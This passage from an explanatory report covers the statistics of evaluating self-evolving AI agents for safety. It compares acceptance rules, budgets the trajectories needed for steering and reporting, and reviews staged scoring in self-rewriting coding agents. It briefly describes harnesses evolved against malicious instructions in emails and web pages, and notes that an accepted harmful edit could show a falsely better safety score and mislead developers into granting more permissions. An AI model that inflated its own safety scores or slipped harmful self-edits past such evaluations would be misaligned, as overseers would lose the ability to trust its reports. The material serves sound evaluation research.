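The number of tasks REUSE needs grows only with the logarithm of the required certainty, so its extreme figure doesn't require billions of tasks. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest improvement that REUSE can detect, √(2d ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of discordant pairs. If 6% of pairs are discordant, detecting a fall of 3.1 points takes about 630 tasks in the first round and 2,850 in round 20 after five acceptances, so a split of a few hundred tasks is too small in either round.

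Their experiments used much larger splits. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model made up to eight proposals for changing a program that classifies types of forest. The table shows results over 30 runs with 2,000 reused test examples. "PACE-style" is a version of PACE with a fixed number of examples.

| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in all 30 runs | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
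| Greedy, best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Equal division of the error budget | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE prevented the false acceptances, but it didn't produce a better program than greedy acceptance. About 19% of greedy's acceptances were false, yet it made enough good changes to reach the same final improvement. With 2,000 examples, greedy's reported improvement was only 0.43 points too high.

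### Why stricter rules did not win whole runs

Hu and Tang's pre-registered October 2026 study is the main evidence against stricter acceptance. When the loop reused its selection items, none of the rules tested ended with better instructions than greedy acceptance. With 16 items, a rule that chose a candidate on half of them and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, and a rule calibrated with data from earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. On question classification, the McNemar test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

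PACE was not among the pre-registered rules. Hu and Tang tested it separately on single decisions, drawing fresh selection items for each one. The table shows the average change in true accuracy per decision, in percentage points.

| Rule | 16 fresh items | 128 fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| McNemar test, 5% level | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Choose on one half, confirm on the other | +0.06 | +0.55 |

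With 16 items, greedy acceptance did harm on average, and the stricter rules avoided this. PACE avoided it mostly by accepting almost nothing, since it needs at least eight more wins than losses to accept a change. With 128 items, greedy acceptance did about as well as the stricter rules.

The results for PACE and those of Hu and Tang are compatible, partly because the two studies measure different things. The *PACE* study counts false acceptances, and stricter rules reduced these in Hu and Tang's runs too. With 16 items, greedy acceptance kept 69 changes, 19 of which lowered accuracy on held-out items. The McNemar test kept three, none of which lowered accuracy, but it also missed most of the improvements.

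Whether a stricter test helps therefore depends heavily on whether real improvements are available. Hu and Tang compared a betting test similar to PACE with greedy acceptance in exploratory runs, using three runs per setting and 64 reused items. On bank messages, where few rewrites helped, the betting test accepted none, so accuracy stayed the same, while greedy acceptance lowered it by 3.6 points. On question types, where improvements were available, the larger model gained 5.9 points with the betting test and 15.4 with greedy acceptance.

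Reusing one split may also make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, because of the lock-in effect described earlier. A strict test may then add little protection.

Strict acceptance rules don't always make lineages more alike. On question types with 16 items, Hu and Tang's smaller model varied more between runs with the McNemar test (a standard deviation of about 12 points) than with greedy acceptance (8 points). The test accepted only two changes in eight runs, so most runs gained nothing while others gained a lot.

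The experiments with TRUST also gave mixed results. They covered three benchmarks and two newer models, with 200 validation tasks and five runs per combination. Final gains averaged 24.8 points for TRUST, 23.6 for greedy acceptance and 22.4 for PACE. TRUST beat greedy acceptance in four of the six combinations, and PACE beat it in two. TRUST had a clearer advantage in avoiding setbacks, with the largest fall from an earlier peak averaging less than 0.1 points, compared with 5.0 for greedy acceptance.

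No single threshold is best in all of these cases. Hu and Tang derive the threshold that gives the largest expected improvement in one round, assuming fresh items and independent, normally distributed errors. It is

−μe²/s²,

where μ is the average true gain of the proposals, s is the standard deviation of those gains, and e is the standard error of the measured gain. If e and s are both 2.3 points and the average proposal does 2 points of harm, a candidate should look at least 2 points better before the loop accepts it. If the average proposal has no effect, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is optimal. A one-sided test at the 5% level always demands about 3.8 points at this level of noise, which is too strict in both cases. If the average proposal did 5 points of harm, the same test would be too lenient.

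### When a wrong acceptance costs more

This threshold gives equal weight to a point lost and a point gained. In a safety loop, wrongly accepting a less safe version may do more harm than missing an improvement. If an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month, accepting an edit that raises its unsafe rate by 1 percentage point causes 100 extra incidents a month. Rejecting an edit that would have lowered the rate by 1 point leaves 100 preventable incidents a month. The monthly harm is the same, but the two errors may not last equally long.

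A loop can propose a rejected improvement again in another form, but a harmful edit that gets accepted usually stays until someone notices the harm. Suppose a missed improvement returns after three rounds on average, while a harmful edit stays for 15. If the gain and loss per round are equally large, accepting the harmful edit reduces safety five times as much as rejecting the improvement does, so the loop should accept an edit only when the probability that it makes the agent safer is above 5/6 (83%). Restoring an older version of the agent also can't undo some harms, such as a leaked password or a deleted database. Accepting a harmful edit can also mislead the developers, who see a better safety score and may give the agent more permissions.

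One exception is when people are already using a dangerous incumbent, because every rejected improvement prolongs the harm. A rule that rejects nearly everything, as the Statistical Gödel Machine did in the TRUST experiments, would leave such an agent as it is. The developer would do better to restrict the agent or take it out of use while the loop searches for a safer version.

The developer also doesn't have to deploy every version the loop accepts. If evolution happens in a closed test environment, a wrong acceptance harms no users, and greedy acceptance may find improvements that a strict test would miss. The developer can then apply a strict test to the version proposed for release, using tasks that were not used during evolution.

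## A worked budget: trajectories for steering a loop, reporting a result and bounding a risk

A hypothetical agent is unsafe in 10% of rollouts, and its developers hope to halve that rate in 20 rounds of evolution. They need trajectories to choose between versions in each round, to report how much safer the last version is than the first, and to support a claim that one especially serious failure, such as deleting a database, is rarer than a given rate.

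The calculations below assume that:

- the tasks are a random sample of those the agent will meet, and there are enough of them to run each one once;
- outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, both within a version and between two versions;
- each task runs under one condition, every rollout finishes, and the judge makes no errors;
- the loop tests one candidate per round and runs it and the incumbent on the same tasks;
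- a reported change must be significant at the 5% level, with 80% power;
- the true unsafe rates of final versions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across lineages.

### The totals

For steering, suppose a useful candidate is 2.5 points safer than the incumbent, so two such candidates would achieve the goal. For the safer version to score better 80% of the time, the standard error of the difference between the scores must be about 3 points. That takes about 130 tasks, by the paired calculation in "How many rollouts it takes to show that safety changed between rounds". Running two versions on 130 tasks in each of 20 rounds takes 5,200 trajectories.

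This standard is lenient, because an equally safe candidate would win about half the time and one that is 2.5 points worse would win 22% of the time. Requiring a significant improvement would take about 1,400 tasks per round, and the whole-run experiments by Hu and Tang give little reason to expect that this would produce a safer agent.

Reporting the change from 10% to 5% takes far fewer trajectories, because the difference is larger and the evaluator measures it only once. The same paired calculation gives about 315 untouched tasks, or 630 trajectories across the first and last versions.

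A claim that the procedure makes agents safer on average needs more lineages, for the reasons given in "Repeating the whole evolution, not only the rollouts". With a spread of 3 points, six lineages are enough to detect an average fall of 5 points. Each lineage needs its own evolution and final test, which brings the total to about 35,000 trajectories.

Bounding the rate of the serious failure at 0.1% takes 3,000 clean rollouts of the final version, according to the rule of three in "How many clean rollouts it takes to bound a rare failure". Each rollout should be on a different task.

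| Purpose | Tasks | Replications | Lineages | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering for 20 rounds | 130 | 1 per version in each round | 1 | 5,200 |
| Reporting the change in one agent | 315 | 1 per version | 1 | 630 |
| Reporting the average effect of the procedure | 130 for steering and 315 for testing, per lineage | 1 per version | 6 | 35,000, including the evolutions |
| Bounding a failure at 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

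A developer who wants to steer the loop, report a result and bound the risk for a single agent therefore needs about 8,800 trajectories. The final version's 315 test rollouts can count towards the 3,000, which reduces the total to about 8,500.

### How the totals change

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Purpose | Change | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|
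| Steering | None | 5,200 |
| Steering | A useful candidate is only 1 point safer | 34,000 |
| Steering | The improvement must be significant, with 80% power | 56,000 |
| Steering | Four candidates per round | 13,000 |
| Steering | Correlation of 0, or of 0.6 | 7,200, or 2,900 |
| Reporting one agent | None | 630 |
| Reporting one agent | The rate falls only to 7.5% | 2,800 |
| Reporting one agent | The rate falls from 2% to 1% | 3,300 |
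| Reporting one agent | Correlation of 0, or of 0.6 | 870, or 380 |
| Reporting one agent | Five attacks on each task | 1,400 |
| Reporting the procedure | None | 35,000 |
| Reporting the procedure | Spread between lineages of 1.5 points, or of 6 | 23,000, or 87,000 |
| Bounding a failure | None | 3,000 |
| Bounding a failure | Bound of 1% | 300 |
| Bounding a failure | Plan that allows one failure | 4,740 |
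| Bounding a failure | The judge catches half of the failures | 6,000 |
| Bounding a failure | Ten rollouts of each task | 6,900 |

(The last row assumes that the failure's probability follows a beta distribution across tasks.)

The size of the improvement matters most. A higher correlation lowers the totals for steering and reporting because both versions run on the same tasks. The rows for five attacks and for ten rollouts show the drawback of too few tasks, which "Repeating rollouts compared with adding tasks" explains.

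Steering also takes more tasks as the unsafe rate falls. Recognizing a candidate that removes a quarter of the risk takes 130 tasks when the unsafe rate is 10% and about 265 when it is 5%. Cai and colleagues similarly show that confirming smaller gains can require more evaluation as an agent approaches its best possible performance. When a loop stops accepting changes, they suggest finding out whether there are no good candidates left or the evaluation is missing them, since more tasks help only in the second case.

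Explaining an improvement can take far more rollouts than showing that it happened. Qu and colleagues put individual parts of the starting harness back into the evolved one. Restoring the original rules raised the average attack success rate from 5.5% to 6.4%, and restoring the original safety memory raised it to 7.7%. Confirming the first difference, 0.9 points, would take about 10,800 independent rollouts of each version.

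### Three ways to spend 7,200 trajectories

Safety Harness Evolution would use 7,200 trajectories if it ran every candidate twice on each of its 90 task–condition pairs. The developers of the imagined agent could spend the same number entirely on steering one lineage, with 180 tasks per version in each round. They could instead evolve three lineages with 45 tasks per version, which takes 5,400 trajectories. The other 1,800 would let them run the starting version and the three final versions on 450 tasks not used in the evolution. As a compromise, they could steer one lineage with 160 tasks per version and test its first and last versions on 400 other tasks.

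| | All on steering | Three lineages and a test | One lineage and a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a candidate 2.5 points safer scores better | 84% | 69% | 83% |
| Power to show that a final version fell from 10% to 5% | No untouched test | 92% for each lineage | 89% |
| Bound on a failure that never occurs in the test | None | 0.7% for each final version | 0.75% |
| 95% interval for the procedure's average effect | Cannot be estimated | Nearly ±8 points | Cannot be estimated |

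Using every trajectory to steer the loop gives it the most accurate scores, but leaves none for an unbiased measurement of the result. Even if no candidate were safer than the original agent, the best-scoring of the 21 versions would appear about 3.5 points safer, assuming the same tasks are risky for all of them.

Evolving three lineages would show whether the results differ widely, but three are too few to establish an average improvement of 5 points. The main benefit may be the chance to choose the safest lineage. If final rates really vary by 3 points, the safest of three will be about 2.4 points safer than the average one, and 450 test tasks are enough to identify it fairly reliably. Whether this makes up for less accurate steering depends on how accurate the steering has to be.

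The evidence on that is mixed. Hu and Tang gave GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, the same budget of 2,250 scored answers with either 16 or 256 selection items. It produced 91 prompts with 16 items and only 9 with 256, yet the true gains in classifying questions were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. The wider search allowed by the smaller set apparently made up for its noisier scores. With MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches a mostly fixed pool of instructions, the larger set raised the gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points but used 16 times as many evaluations.

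For a developer who will deploy one frozen agent, the compromise is better than using every trajectory for steering. It lowers the chance of recognizing a useful candidate by about one point but provides a trustworthy final result.

### Scoring candidates in stages

A loop can save trajectories by testing every candidate on a few tasks and only the promising ones on more. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a coding agent that rewrites its own code. On software-repair tasks, each new agent first attempted 10, to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed attempted another 50. An agent attempted a further 140 if it had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the two best agents so far.

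Of the 80 agents in one run, about 41 could still edit code. The first two stages therefore took about 2,850 trajectories, and the third stage took another 140 for each agent that reached it. Running every agent on all 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 trajectories.

Among other biases, the method can inflate an agent's final score. An agent reaches the third stage partly because it was lucky on the first 60 tasks, and those tasks make up 30% of its score on all 200. If luck raised the 60-task score by 10 points, the 200-task score would be 3 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting only the score on the 140 new tasks, as long as nobody uses that score to choose the winner.

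The early tasks may also be unrepresentative. The first ten in the Darwin Gödel Machine all came from Django, and the next 50 came from Django and one other project. A screen like this could reject a change that helps mainly on other kinds of tasks.

Ten tasks are enough to notice that an agent no longer works, but not to compare low unsafe rates. An agent with a 10% unsafe rate has no unsafe outcomes in ten tasks 35% of the time, while one with a 5% rate has at least one 40% of the time. A safety loop might therefore screen candidates on tasks the incumbent failed. But at a 10% unsafe rate and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, the incumbent would fail again on only 37% of those tasks. An edit with no effect would seem to fix the other 63%, unless the loop also reran the incumbent.

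In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolve harnesses that protect agents from malicious instructions in emails and web pages. They test candidates in stages. Checks that take little compute reject candidates that crash or lose too much usefulness, and only the remaining candidates go through the full set of attacks. This reduces the number of attacked rollouts without rejecting any candidate because of a noisy safety score from a small sample, although a candidate can still fail the usefulness check by chance.

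### Choosing which version to test next

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), another self-improving coding agent, has no fixed stages. It tests one agent on one task at a time and chooses the agent by Thompson sampling. Before each evaluation, it draws a random number for every agent from a beta distribution based on that agent's successes and failures, then tests the agent with the highest number. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it still gets chances, while one that keeps failing gets fewer.

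This method and the Darwin Gödel Machine each ran 800 evaluations, but this method used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. The saving in computing time came partly from running evaluations and edits in parallel. Their final agents solved 34 and 32 of 60 tasks, respectively (56.7% and 53.3%).

With Thompson sampling, an agent that is unlucky at first may get few further tests, so its score stays too low. Running the tests in parallel also makes early scores too high, because easy tasks finish sooner. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten completed tasks, after which their scores dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks. In a safety test, a run in which the agent refuses immediately finishes before one in which it works for an hour and then causes harm, so a version with few results may look too safe. Comparing versions only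 on tasks that both have finished avoids this.

The method makes its final choice using a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate, the first percentile of its beta distribution. A safety loop could similarly choose the version with the lowest upper bound on its unsafe rate. A version with no unsafe outcomes in 10 rollouts has a 95% upper bound of 26%, while one with 10 unsafe outcomes in 200 has a bound of about 8%, so the loop would choose the second.

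The study also suggests that even a precise score for an agent is of limited use in predicting how well its descendants will perform. In the two earlier methods it tested, an agent's own score correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the best performance among its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore pools the results of an agent and its descendants to decide which agent to modify. This pooled rate may help guide the search, but it isn't the success rate of any single version.

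### Stopping early

A loop can also stop testing a candidate early if the result already seems clear. Suppose it checks a candidate version of the imagined agent after 65 of the 130 tasks, and rejects the candidate if it has had more unsafe outcomes than the incumbent. This would reject 81% of candidates that are 5 points less safe, so scoring such candidates would take about 40% fewer runs. But a candidate that is 2.5 points safer would win about 71% of the time instead of 80%. The check is therefore useful mainly when most candidates are less safe than the incumbent.

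Stopping early to accept a candidate needs more care, because applying an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm. The betting test in *PACE* allows for repeated checks, but Hu and Tang point out that its guarantee fails if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses its tasks.

A valid test still exaggerates a candidate's advantage when it stops on a lucky streak. For example, a candidate that passes after eight straight wins appears never to do worse than the incumbent. Estimating its true advantage requires a separate measurement, with the number of rollouts fixed in advance.

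### Replicating where outcomes vary

Repeating a task that always has the same outcome adds no information. For a fixed set of tasks, the most precise plan gives task i a number of rollouts proportional to

√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

a rule known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

Suppose the imagined agent is unsafe in 37% of rollouts on 27 of 100 tasks and always safe on the other 73. Its overall unsafe rate is 10%, and the correlation between rollouts of the same task is 0.3. With 500 rollouts, running each task five times gives a standard error of 1.1 points for those 100 tasks. An evaluator who knew which tasks were risky could reduce it to 0.6 points by running the safe tasks once each and the risky ones about 16 times each. For a claim about similar tasks, that allocation would reduce the standard error only from 2.0 to 1.8 points, while running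 500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.3.

In practice, the evaluator has to discover which tasks are risky, and the search can badly bias the result. Suppose they run every task twice and spend the other 300 rollouts only on tasks with an unsafe outcome. About 40% of the risky tasks will pass both runs and stay recorded as perfectly safe. Averaging the measured rates over tasks then gives an unsafe rate of about 6.4% instead of 10%. To avoid this, the evaluator can use the first two runs only to decide how many more runs each task gets, give every task at least one more, and calculate the rate from the new runs alone.

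### What trajectories cost

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one evolution of the Darwin Gödel Machine on software-repair tasks cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. Evaluating an agent on 60 of those tasks cost $350, or $5.83 per trajectory. On Polyglot, a set of smaller programming exercises that they ran with a cheaper model, 60 tasks cost $5, or about 8 cents each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine study's experiments with three methods cost about $5,000.

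The next table applies the two prices per trajectory to the imagined agent. They are from 2025 and exclude the cost of writing edits.

| Budget | At $5.83 each | At 8.3 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 630 to report the change in one agent | $3,700 | $53 |
| 3,000 to bound a failure at 0.1% | $17,500 | $250 |
| 7,200 for one of the plans above | $42,000 | $600 |
| 35,000 to evaluate the procedure | $204,000 | $2,900 |

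These prices strongly affect how many lineages a study can afford. Zhang and colleagues ran the whole evolution three times on Polyglot, where the final agents averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Six evolutions on software repair would have cost $132,000, at $22,000 each.

Token counts are easier to compare over time than prices. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories using 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, 7,200 trajectories would use about 3 billion tokens.

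### Figures to publish

*Evolution Under Fire* reports exact counts as well as percentages. With GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks fell from 282 to 17 of 560, and the agent completed 28 of 60 clean tasks, compared with 27 before. A reader can calculate a standard error directly from these counts if the 560 attacked cases are independent. If they are instead variations of the 60 clean tasks, and outcomes within each task have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much information as about 160 independent cases. A fall this large would still be clear with 160 cases, but a smaller one might not be.

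A study of an evolving agent should therefore publish:

- **One row per rollout**, with its lineage, version, task, condition, replication and outcome. Lin and colleagues label their scores in nearly this way. Readers can use such a file to calculate the correlation within tasks, compare versions task by task and resample whole tasks or lineages. For 7,200 trajectories, the file would be small.
- **Counts for each version and condition**, including unsafe, partially unsafe, invalid and unfinished rollouts.
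- **Every lineage that the researchers started**, with its final result and the reason it ended.
- **Every candidate's score**, including the rejected ones, with the acceptance rule and whether the loop measured the incumbent again.
- **The role of each task** in proposing changes, selecting them or testing the result, and how often anyone looked at the test scores.
- **The starting and final versions' scores on both the selection and the test tasks.** Hu and Tang recommend reporting the held-out score and its standard error alongside the selection score.
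- **The planned number of rollouts**, any rule for stopping early or adding more, and the order in which the rollouts ran.
- **The judge's errors on human-labeled rollouts**, separately for the first and last versions.
- **The model versions, temperature, time limits, tokens and cost**, so that others can repeat the study and plan a larger one.
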